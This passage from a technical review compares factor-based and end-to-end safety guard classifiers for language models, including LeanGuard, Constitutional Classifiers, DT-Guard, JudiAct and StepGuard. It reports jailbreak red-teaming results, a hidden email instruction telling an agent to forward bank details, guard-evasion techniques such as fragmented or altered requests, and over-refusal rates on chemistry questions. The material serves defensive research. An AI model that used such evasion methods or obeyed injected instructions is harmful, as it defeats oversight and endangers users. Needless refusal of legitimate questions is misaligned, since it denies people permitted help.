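*PL-Guard* (2026) is the most direct descendant. A language model estimates probabilities for statements that the policy mentions, based on a request and reply, and a program in ProbLog, a logic language that handles probabilities, derives the verdict from them. The program uses these probabilities directly, so a factor at 0.55 isn't rounded to "yes" before the reasoning starts. *PL-Guard* argues against "policy prompting", where a developer gives a model the written policy and asks it to follow the text. That combines reading the case with applying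 the policy, and makes the guard hard to debug.

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) applies the same division of labour to images. It presents GUARDEN, which compiles safety regulations into executable logic and checks them against what a photograph shows. On the paper's own benchmark, explicit rules improved accuracy where regulations were complex. Workplace-style regulations suit this design because they already specify the factors and how they combine, whereas few written policies for chatbots are that exact.

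## The case for learning the verdict directly from labels

When a policy doesn't spell out its factors, the developers of a structured guard have to choose them and may leave out something that matters. An end-to-end guard doesn't need a list of factors, because it learns from the labels whatever in the text predicts the verdict.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes moderation as a "bounded labeling decision". The guard answers a short question with two possible answers, such as whether a request is harmful. A task like that may not need intermediate steps. If it doesn't, factors mostly add work, because people or a language model must label them for training and the guard must compute them for every message. A single prediction is faster and can use details that the factors omit.

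### What a list of factors leaves out

Suppose a developer has 1,000 exchanges about medicines and knows the true values of I, S and R for each. In 200 of them, the user shows no intent to harm (I = 0), and the reply gives steps that could cause harm (S = 1) and contains no refusal (R = 0). Careful reviewers judge 120 of these replies harmful because they work as a manual. The reviewers judge the other 80 harmless because those replies only state which doses to stay below, as a package leaflet does, though a reader could misuse that information too.

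The verdict rule receives the same three values for all 200 exchanges, so a deterministic rule must give them all the same verdict. It makes 80 errors if that verdict is unsafe and 120 if it is safe. Every deterministic rule therefore makes at least 80 errors, or 8% of the 1,000, even if it gets the other 800 right. Guessing doesn't help, because a rule that marks each of the 200 unsafe with probability q makes 80q + 120(1 − q) errors on average, which is never below 80.

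For a whole set of cases, the smallest possible number of errors is

minimum errors = sum over all combinations of factor values of min(harmful cases, harmless cases)

This is zero only if no combination contains both harmful and harmless cases, which is what it means for the factors to be sufficient.

An end-to-end guard receives the 200 texts themselves, which differ, so the minimum of 80 errors doesn't apply to it. It could still make more than 80, because it has to learn the difference between a manual and a leaflet from a limited number of examples and may learn something else. Koh and colleagues' x-ray results showed that a bottleneck can reduce the number of examples needed, so the information argument should matter most when labelled verdicts are plentiful.

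Many factor-based guards pass scores to the rule instead of yes-or-no values. If the classifier for S gives most of the manuals 0.9 and most of the leaflets 0.7, a rule with a threshold of 0.8 can separate them and make fewer than 80 errors. But the true value of S is 1 in all 200 cases, so the gain in accuracy comes from leakage.

### Adding factors and paying for them

The obvious fix is to add the missing factor. Let D be 1 if a reply contains enough detail to act on, and suppose D is 1 for 110 of the 120 harmful replies and 10 of the 80 harmless ones. D then splits the 200 cases into two groups.

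| D | Harmful | Harmless | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The minimum falls from 80 errors to 20, and another well-chosen factor could lower it further. In principle this answers the objection completely.

Each added yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations someone has to review, so three factors give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Each factor also needs labels. Na's training set has 127,465 examples, so ten factors would require almost 1.3 million labels on top of the verdicts. And someone has to notice that D is missing, probably by studying cases the guard has already got wrong.

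Few developers could pay people for that many labels, so they usually ask a model to produce them. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects concept bottleneck models for images. The study used three datasets with reference labels for every concept: synthetic pictures of 3D shapes, celebrity faces and birds. Three models that link images with text then labelled the same concepts.

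The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On birds, the best labeller had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. On faces, the best reached 69% and 67%. On the synthetic shapes, CLIP reached only 32% and 30%, although the concepts were as simple as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pictures were too unlike the labellers' training images. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which labels one set of factors well will label another set well.

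They also trained bottleneck models on these labels. The table shows the results on faces, where the task was to predict the dataset's gender label from 39 other attributes. The leakage score uses the attributes least related to the gender label. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better a simple classifier predicts that label from the model's values for those attributes than from their true values.

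| Source of attribute labels | F1 on the final answer | Attribute accuracy score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| CLIP (LaBo model) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLIP (label-free model) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The models with machine-made labels answered at least as well as the one with reference labels, but their attributes were much less accurate. (Debole and colleagues describe the attribute score as an area under the ROC curve, where guessing would give 0.5, but several scores are well below that, so they may have rescaled it.) A guard with the same problem would give good verdicts but a list of factors that a reviewer shouldn't trust, and its benchmark F1 wouldn't reflect this. Reference labels didn't prevent leakage either, and on birds the models with machine-made labels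 leaked less than the one with reference labels.

Developers can add factors, but a guard that improves as a result may not be judging each new factor accurately. Debole and colleagues got lower bird-recognition scores than the original papers on the same models, some of which used up to ten thousand machine-written concepts. They suggest that a long list lets more information about the answer through even when the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful.

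These are image tasks, and a language model may well label text more reliably. End-to-end guards also depend on machine-made labels, such as GPT-4's in WildGuardMix. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels more often on refusals than on harmful replies, so in that dataset the factor was easier to label than the verdict. Structured guards do need more labels, but that doesn't mean each factor label is worse than a verdict label.

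### LeanGuard: removing the reasoning

If moderation is a bounded labelling task, a small model trained only on verdicts should do about as well as a larger one that reasons first. Na tested this in June 2026 with LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder processes a whole text at once and outputs numbers, whereas a decoder such as Llama generates its output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. LeanGuard performs the same three classification tasks as WildGuard, with a separate prediction for each and no rule to combine them.

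The training data came from GuardReasoner, and each example has the three labels and a written chain of reasoning. LeanGuard learned from the labels alone. Na measured F1 on 13 public test sets and averaged the results for the three questions. LeanGuard scored 82.90 over three training runs, compared with 82.05 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 82.50 for the 3-billion-parameter version. LeanGuard also matched the smaller GuardReasoner when limited to 512 tokens of each case, and came within about 0.6 points of that model with a quarter of the training data.

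LeanGuard does not reason, but it also differs from GuardReasoner in architecture and pretraining, so Na claims only that a small classifier is sufficient. The controlled comparison is between two versions of the same decoder, trained identically except that one learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, while the other learned to write only the labels.

| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
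|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |

The difference of 0.07 on Llama is well within the variation between training runs, so reasoning had no measurable effect on that model. Na puts less weight on T5, whose large gap may come from its difficulty in generating long text. Each version was trained on the data only once. The released GuardReasoner, which was trained for longer, scores 0.63 above the label-only Llama, so reasoning might help a little with more training. Na's conclusion extends the result to 3 billion parameters, but the evidence at that size comes from comparing GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, which have different base models.

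#### Speed

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation:

cost of reasoning guard / cost of encoder ≥ (T + 1) × (decoder parameters / encoder parameters)

Here T is the number of reasoning tokens. The decoder is about three times as large, and T is on the order of a hundred. The formula assumes the decoder rereads the whole input for every token it writes, but software for running language models normally stores those earlier calculations, so the true difference in computation is probably much smaller. The difference in waiting time is harder to avoid, because the decoder has to write its tokens one after another. Na is considering robots, whose guard may have to answer within a single control step.

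#### False alarms and wrong labels

A company whose users mostly send harmless messages can't tolerate many false alarms, so Na set the thresholds so that each guard flagged 1% of the safe cases. At that setting, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to the reasoning guard giving nearly every case a score close to 0 or 1. If several per cent of the safe cases share the top scores with most of the harmful ones, no threshold can separate those safe cases from the harmful ones.

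This is a large practical difference, but Na doesn't report the same measurement for the label-only Llama, so the cause could be the decoder, the reasoning or how Na extracted a score from the reasoning guard's output. LeanGuard also missed more than half of the harmful cases at this setting, so it may not be good enough for a product that needs so few false alarms.

Na then corrupted a share of the training labels at random and trained again.

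| Labels corrupted | LeanGuard | T5, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, half as much as T5. Na presents this as evidence against the belief that heavier reasoning guards are more robust, but both models in the test learned from labels alone. A reasoning guard trained on the same corrupted data might have done better or worse. Random errors are also the easiest kind for a guard to tolerate, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas a guard would learn the mistake if annotators all misread the same kind of reply.

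#### A verdict settled in advance

Na concludes that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before it reasons and that the reasoning mostly justifies it, which would explain why the reasoning makes so little difference. Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each case and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict in only 5.08% of cases. Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise the verdict just before the guard gave it. Near the start of the reasoning, the probe's average confidence in the harmful class was already about 0.67, the same as at the end.

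The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't quite establish it. Stable verdicts don't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because different lines of correct reasoning can lead to the same verdict, just as two people can solve a sum by different methods and get the same answer. Average confidence can also stay flat while confidence rises in some cases and falls in others. And 5% is not negligible when the guards being compared differ by less than one point of F1.

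Na adds that reasoning written from the text can't contain information about the verdict that the text lacks. The same is true of factors. But either could still make the verdict easier to compute, and Na expects reasoning to help with policies that have several steps or rules that build on one another. The public benchmarks mostly don't test such policies, and Na says they may be too easy for reasoning to help.

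The main limitation of LeanGuard's results is that they concern free-form reasoning. Na lists R²-Guard among the reasoning guards but doesn't test it or any other guard that combines factors with a rule. GuardReasoner's text didn't have to pass through a fixed formula, so its failure to improve the verdict is weak evidence about whether such a formula would. A direct test could give the same encoder separate outputs for intent, harm type and severity, fit a verdict rule to them, and compare the result with LeanGuard on the same data. Na does establish that a factor-based guard has a strong competitor that needs little compute.

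### Constitutional Classifiers: a written policy, a learned verdict

LeanGuard took its labels from an existing dataset. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead generates its labels from a written policy. Anthropic developed the method to protect its Claude models against universal jailbreaks. These jailbreaks work on most questions in a dangerous subject, so they could guide someone without expertise through a whole process.

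The developers' policy, which they call a constitution, lists restricted and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining common medications and school chemistry. A language model writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers then translate and rephrase these, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping their meaning. They fine-tune smaller classifiers on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

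In use, the classifier for requests reads the conversation with a short description of its task and predicts whether the conversation is harmful. The classifier for replies updates a harm score with every token, and the software stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. Neither classifier works out which category applies and looks up the consequence, because the constitution affects their verdicts only through training. Reading the constitution therefore shows what the developers wanted the guard to learn, but not whether it learned it.

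The permitted list mattered as much as the restricted one. Including examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40% compared with training on only the fixed pool of harmless text. These examples probably helped the classifiers place the boundary more precisely, so they could block more harmful requests for the same number of false alarms.

#### Robustness and refusals

An early prototype was robust but unusable. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

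An improved version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, limited to chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also describes a public demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 people tried to break the system. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

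Sharma and colleagues compared the improved classifiers with a larger Claude model prompted to do the same job directly, with 32 examples, or with step-by-step reasoning. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, with fewer extra refusals and lower costs. This result supports training a model to reach a verdict over prompting it to do so. The comparison doesn't test verdict rules, because none of the prompted versions used a verdict rule.

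Although the average refusal rate is low, the classifiers can be a problem for people who ask about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam set, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a sample of real chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on hard questions to the classifiers' limited understanding, and larger classifiers did make fewer errors. The classifiers might also have learned to treat technical vocabulary as a sign of danger, but a single harm score isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

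#### The successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks on requests and replies with one classifier that judges a reply in the context of its request. The single classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a first stage that uses less compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to that classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations. The probe adds almost no compute because Claude already computes those activations while writing its reply.

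| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A "serious" vulnerability here is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is

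z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

This is an explicit formula, but it doesn't make the system factor-based, because both inputs are estimates of the same verdict.

The training labels are equally plain, with one yes-or-no label for each whole exchange. But the guard has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's harm score averaged over the latest tokens and τ is a constant. Positions that look harmless get very little weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as safe, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm. The probe learns roughly where the harm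 begins without anyone having to label it, as supporters of end-to-end training hope.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% figure compares that rate with an earlier increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, which was measured on a different sample with a different policy. Compared with the previous design in the table, the final system's refusal rate is about a third lower, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in compute is much larger.

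The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the previous design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. Even with no real improvement, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. The paid testers had found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

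Neither paper includes a factor-based guard for comparison, but the method could make one easier to build. The language model writes each request to fit a particular category in the constitution, so labeling the type of content takes almost no extra work. Anthropic's developers could train a classifier on those categories and apply a fixed rule to its output. They would still have to check that the generated text fits its intended category, because these labels would also be machine-made.

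## The case for using factors in training but not as the final rule

Anthropic's finished classifiers don't have to output a category. A developer could train a guard model to predict named factors as well, while still letting its verdict depend on anything in the text. The factor labels might teach the model what matters, and the unrestricted verdict might avoid the errors that a fixed rule makes when its list of factors is incomplete.

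### Adding factors to the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Multi-task training adds a term for each factor:

total loss = verdict loss + λ1 × (loss on factor 1) + ... + λk × (loss on factor k)

Each λ sets how much its factor counts in the training loss, as in Koh and colleagues' joint training. Their models computed the label from the concepts alone, but in a multi-task guard the factors and the verdict share most of the network, so the verdict can use any information in the shared layers.

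Suppose the poisoner's request is labelled unsafe with an intent to harm, and the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 because the request contains the word "dangerous". The verdict loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, so training on the verdict alone would change very little. If the guard gives "intent to harm" only 0.2, the intent term adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and most of the correction goes into recognising intent. The shared layers then have to detect the poisoner's comment that the relative mustn't notice. But nothing in the loss makes the verdict depend on that comment, so the guard could learn to recognise intent and still flag requests because they contain the word "dangerous".

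Many guards write their labels as text, one after another. If the guard writes the intent I before the verdict v, the loss on one example is

−log p(I | x) − log p(v | x, I)

Here the model generates the intent I before the verdict v, so the verdict is conditioned on the intent. The intent would determine the verdict only if p(v | x, I) were the same for every text x with the same I. GLiGuard's fixed decision rules meet the equivalent condition for their own factors, since texts with the same factors always get the same verdict.

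The 200 exchanges about medicines have identical values of I, S and R, but a conditioned verdict can still distinguish the manuals from the leaflets. However, when a reviewer corrects a factor, the verdict may not change accordingly.

A guard model can also drop the factors after training. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes PerceptGuard, which checks requests made to audio and video generators. PerceptGuard is a single model trained to classify safety, recognise the type of attack and write a rationale. In use, a small output layer predicts only safety from the shared representation, although the model can still write an explanation on request.

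### DT-Guard: three labels and no written reasoning

*DT-Guard*, from a team at Ant Group, keeps its factors in the output. The team started with 1,918,565 items from existing safety datasets and had a language model, GLM-5.1, annotate each one. For each item, GLM-5.1 wrote its reasoning, then chose an intent, one of nine risk categories and a safety label, in that order. The team kept the item if the new safety label matched the original. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 tried three more times. If all three attempts agreed on a new label, experts either confirmed it or discarded the item. If they disagreed, the item was labeled "borderline". Balancing the mix of labels then reduced the set to 811,897 items.

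The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on several versions of this data. In every test below, the guard wrote its labels without any reasoning. Scores are F1 averaged over ten benchmarks for requests and seven for replies.

| Training data | Requests | Replies | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intent labels, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Intent labels, no reasoning | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
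| Intent labels, reasoning on every item | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on half the items | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on all borderline items and half of the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

Intent labels raised the average score on requests by 0.8 points, but more than half of that gain came from HarmBench, where F1 rose from 0.947 to 0.995. HarmBench has no safe requests, so the guard may have scored higher there just by flagging more. Without HarmBench, the average gain is about 0.4 points. If the labels had taught the guard to recognise intent, F1 should also have improved on WildGuardTest's disguised requests and on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. It didn't change on WildGuardTest and rose by only 0.3 points on XSTest.

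How the intent label is defined may explain this. "Normal" means a benign intent or a safe reply, "risky" means unsafe content without an attack technique, and "attack" means an unsafe request that uses one. The label therefore determines the verdict for nearly everything except the borderline items, which make up 5.5% of the data. Beyond that, it only separates risky items from attacks, and only 1.35% of items are attacks. So the ablation mostly tests whether a guard does better when it writes a rough verdict before the final one. A label that described only what the user wants, not whether the content is safe, might do better or worse.

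Training the guard with reasoning on every item reduced the average from 0.856 to 0.828. The team attributes the drop to the guard learning to reason before giving its labels, then not being allowed to reason in use. That is plausible, but testing it would require scores for the same model with reasoning switched on.

The best version in the table had reasoning on all the borderline items and about half of the others, though it is often summarised as having reasoning on borderline items only. The version above it differs only in lacking reasoning on half of the borderline items, about 22,000 of the 811,897 items in total. Adding that reasoning moved the average by two points, four times the effect of the intent labels. F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.936 on XSTest but fell from 0.772 to 0.702 on SORRY-Bench. Either reasoning on borderline items has a large effect, or scores on individual benchmarks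 vary a lot from one training run to the next.

The finished guard scores 0.878, compared with 0.858 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Most of the later gain came from a stage that trained the guard to prefer its own correct answers on items it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The team didn't repeat that stage without intent labels, so the final score can't be credited to the labels.

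### Intents written by people

DT-Guard's intents came from GLM-5.1, but *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) collected them from people. The researchers trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix and used them to select requests from the rest with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then wrote one sentence about what each user was trying to obtain and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful.

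One request, for example, sets up a dystopian future and a sharpshooter called Raven, then asks how to hit targets in PUBG. The annotator described the intent as getting tips on improving aim in a video game and marked the request completely safe. That description is closer to the ordinary meaning of intent than DT-Guard's three classes are, and it can't be inferred from the verdict.

The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests. The students' harm labels matched WildGuardMix's for only 72% of the requests. Their descriptions of intent were also closer to each other than to a language model's. On a similarity scale where identical meanings score 1, pairs of sentences by two students averaged 0.62, while pairs by a student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.50.

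Ferrao and colleagues used the dataset in four training methods.

#### Copying the annotations

In the cleanest comparison, researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model to write only the harm label and another copy to write the intent and then the label. On two validation sets from outside WildGuardMix, the label-only model had an F1 of 0.668 and the intent model had an F1 of 0.750. That is a large difference, but the researchers also used these sets to choose the learning rates, so both scores are probably a little high.

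Some of the gain doesn't need intent labels. Before any fine-tuning, asking the model to state the intent before the label raised F1 from 0.631 to 0.670. The human-written intent labels seem to have added more, because fine-tuning on the label alone gained about as much as the prompt change, and intent fine-tuning gained about twice as much again.

#### Learning from wrong intents

They next collected wrong intents from the fine-tuned model and trained it to prefer the human ones. The version they selected had an average F1 of 0.812 on five test benchmarks, up from 0.792 before this training. But across ten runs with different sets of wrong intents, the average was 0.795, with a standard deviation of 0.010. With that spread, we would expect the best of ten runs to score about 0.810, so the selected run is weak evidence that the method works.

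#### Imitating a larger model's reasoning

In the third method, smaller models learned to imitate reasoning written by larger ones. The reasoning came with no intent, an intent inferred by the larger model, or a human intent. A version with an intent scored best for 9 of the 12 pairs of models, but chance alone would give 8, because two of the three versions included an intent.

A follow-up on one pair is more convincing. Training on WildGuardMix's labels gave an average F1 of 0.800. Using the students' harm labels raised it to 0.811, and adding their intents raised it to 0.822, so better verdict labels helped as much as the intent factor did.

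#### Rewarding a faithful intent

The last method was reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Every answer had to include reasoning, an intent and a verdict. In one version, the reward depended only on giving the right verdict in the right format. In the other, it also depended on how well the intent matched the human one, as judged by another language model.

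| Test set | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and intent rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| Average | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The intent reward slightly lowered the score on WildGuardTest, which is the closest of these benchmarks to the training data. The gains came mainly on XSTest and on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and both are less similar to the training data. If that pattern is real, intent labels help a guard more with unfamiliar data than with familiar data, which is a better argument for them than the average score. But AEGIS 2.0 is also from outside WildGuardMix, and the score on it fell by 2.5 points.

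A model that conditions its verdict on a request's intent can describe the intent correctly and still get the verdict wrong. In 71 cases, the earlier fine-tuned model flagged a harmless ToxicChat request that the reinforcement-learning model passed. In six of those, both models described the intent correctly and in nearly the same words. A fixed rule applied to the fine-tuned model's stated intent would have got those six right, provided it could interpret a free-form sentence.

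### Labelling how the context changes the verdict

A dataset can also specify how a judgement should change when one part of the input changes. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for requests that come with images. Its guard, JudiAct, chooses between four actions: allow, warn, review (ask for clarification or verification) and refuse. If a user asks where the elevator is and the picture shows a fire, the guard should warn, because the user still needs to know the way out.

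Annotators labelled five diagnostic states for the 20,126 training cases: risk visible in the image, risk from combining the image with the request, the user's intent, whether a rule requires intervention, and whether a proposed answer itself does harm. Each state records whether the question is relevant, whether the evidence is available and whether there is a risk. Two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the risk labels and 85.5% of the actions, so these factors were no easier to label than the verdict.

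Some cases come in sets of four, which pair two images with two requests under the same rules. One set uses two photographs of a lifting sling, only one of which shows the damage. The table gives the label for risk from the combination.

| | Lift a load with the sling | Use it in a lesson, with no load |
|---|---|---|
| Damage visible | 1 | 0 |
| Damage not visible | 0 | 0 |

He and colleagues summarise a set by how much more the request matters with one image than with the other:

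Δ = (f00 − f01) − (f10 − f11)

Here the first index is the image and the second is the request, so Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A guard that adds separate scores for the image and the request would always get Δ = 0. It could learn that damage is bad and lifting is risky, but not that the damage matters only if someone lifts something.

The training loss includes a term that compares the total score of the correct labels in each of these groups with the score of every other way to distribute the same labels within the group. For the sling, the single 1 could go in any of four places, and the model has to score the correct arrangement highest. Giving every case a higher risk score doesn't help, because that raises the scores of all four arrangements equally.

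#### Are the states used at inference?

JudiAct computes the states when it judges a new case. It writes three short notes on the facts, the condition that governs the help, and the relevant rule. It then reads a fixed form with a slot for each state and a final slot for the action, and takes its predictions from the probabilities at each slot. The slots contain question marks, which are never replaced by the predicted states. When the model predicts the action, it can use its internal activations at the earlier slots, along with the image, request, rules and notes. Changing a predicted state by hand would therefore not change the action.

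#### What the diagnostic labels added

The paper's main result is that training raises the model's average F1 across the four actions by 31.4 points on requests. Training on the actions alone raises it by 29.9 points.

| Training | Requests | Proposed answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.84 | 42.48 |
| Actions only | 73.77 | 69.92 |
| With diagnostic labels | 74.02 | 70.13 |
| With diagnostic labels and group comparisons | 75.19 | 70.68 |
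| Final guard | 75.28 | 71.21 |

The diagnostic labels added about a quarter of a point, and the group comparisons added more. The labels looked more useful on SIUO, a separate test where a harmless image and a harmless request can be dangerous together. When the guard checked requests before the chatbot answered, adding the labels raised the share of answers that were both safe and useful from 37.7% to 43.1%. SIUO has only 167 cases, so the increase amounts to nine answers. Adding the group comparisons then reduced the share to 40.7%.

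On 60 test sets where the effect of the request depends on the image, JudiAct correctly labelled the combined risk in all four cases for 19 sets. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model it was built on and the 8-billion-parameter version did so for none. But JudiAct chose all four actions correctly in only 20 sets, compared with 18 and 22 for the untrained models. Those models usually answer "allow", which is right for most of these cases, so the comparison makes them look better than they are. Even so, JudiAct's much better diagnoses hardly improved its actions on the cases they were meant to help with, which is the risk of not having the factors determine the verdict. JudiAct did better on another 60 sets without such an interaction, choosing all four actions correctly in 29, against 9 and 12 for the untrained models.

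### A malicious context and a safe action

Factor labels have a clearer use when two things that often occur together need different verdicts. Suppose an AI agent is summarising a user's emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank details. The context is malicious whatever the agent does next, but if the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the summary, its behaviour is safe.

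*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels the presence of risk separately from the safety of the action. Its guard checks an agent's next action before the agent carries it out, and outputs a verdict on the action, whether a source of risk is present and what type it is. If an agent encounters a hidden instruction but continues safely, training on the verdict alone would teach the guard to give that instruction less weight, although the guard needs to detect it to judge the next step. With both labels, the guard can learn that the danger is present and the action is still safe. DT-Guard's "normal" class merges the two, because it includes safe replies to harmful requests.

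The training data makes it hard for a guard to ignore the difference between a malicious context and an unsafe action. A language model generates a sequence of actions that ends badly, then rewrites it from the first unsafe step. In one rewrite the agent declines the risky action, and in another it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A guard that flagged every malicious context would get both rewrites wrong. Another harmless sequence uses the same tools, so the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as signs of danger. Adding those harmless sequences raised F1 on one benchmark from 69.2 to 75.2.

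Zheng and colleagues also trained the guard on only two sources of risk, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside content. On the other six, it was 74.9% accurate, close to the 76.8% of a guard trained on all eight and far above the 49.6% of the original model. These tests support the choice of training examples but don't show how much the separate label contributes. The label didn't prevent false alarms. After supervised training, the guard correctly judged 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Further training that gave extra weight to whichever class was doing worse changed those figures to 86.4% and 78.4%.

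### Noise and robustness

Ferrao and colleagues' ten repeated runs show roughly how much scores vary by chance. If one run's average F1 has a standard deviation of about 0.010, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014. DT-Guard's gain of 0.005 from intent labels and JudiAct's gain of about 0.002 from diagnostic labels are well within that range, and the intent reward's gain of 0.018 is only slightly outside it. The gain of 0.082 from copying human intents is far too large to dismiss as chance, even allowing for its smaller set of benchmarks.

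This yardstick is crude, since results may vary less between runs when a model is trained on much more data. But DT-Guard reports no repeated runs that could provide a better one, and JudiAct's confidence intervals only reflect variation from the choice of test cases for a single training run.

The one large gain also came from by far the smallest dataset. When there are fewer than 1,400 training annotations, a model can learn much more from a sentence about intent than from another "safe" or "harmful" label, whereas with 811,897 items it may already learn most of what intent labels could add from the verdicts. Dataset size may not be the whole explanation, because AIMS also differs from DT-Guard's data in having human intents that don't restate the verdict.

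A guard with better average accuracy isn't necessarily harder to fool. PerceptGuard provides the most suggestive evidence on this point. The table compares the share of harmful requests it caught with the share caught by GuardReasoner-Omni, a reasoning guard that also accepts text, images, audio and video.

| How the request expresses the harm | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 85.9% | 85.4% |
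| Jailbreak | 51.0% | 83.1% |
| Text or speech altered to mislead the guard | 50.0% | 94.9% |
| Split into harmless-looking fragments | 52.1% | 91.7% |

PerceptGuard does no better than the other guard on direct requests but far better on disguised ones, as training on attack types should make it. But the two guards differ in much more than their factor labels, and Jiang and colleagues designed PerceptGuard after studying these same kinds of attack. All 11,024 requests in the benchmark are harmful, so a guard that had learned to flag anything unusual would score just as well.

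## Whether named factors stop a guard from learning shortcuts

Supporters of factor-based guards argue that a surface cue can change the verdict only by changing a factor. How much this protects a guard depends on the training data, because a factor classifier can learn the same shortcut if the cue predicts the factor as well as it predicts the verdict.

### Where the refusal shortcut comes from

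To train a guard on replies, developers need harmful and harmless replies to the same kinds of request. They often get the harmless ones from a chatbot with safety training, which refuses, and the harmful ones from a chatbot without it, which complies. Feng and colleagues audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, GuardReasoner's training set, for the side effect of this practice. The table covers only replies to harmful requests.

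| What the reply does | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies | Harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | | 21,286 | 43,074 |

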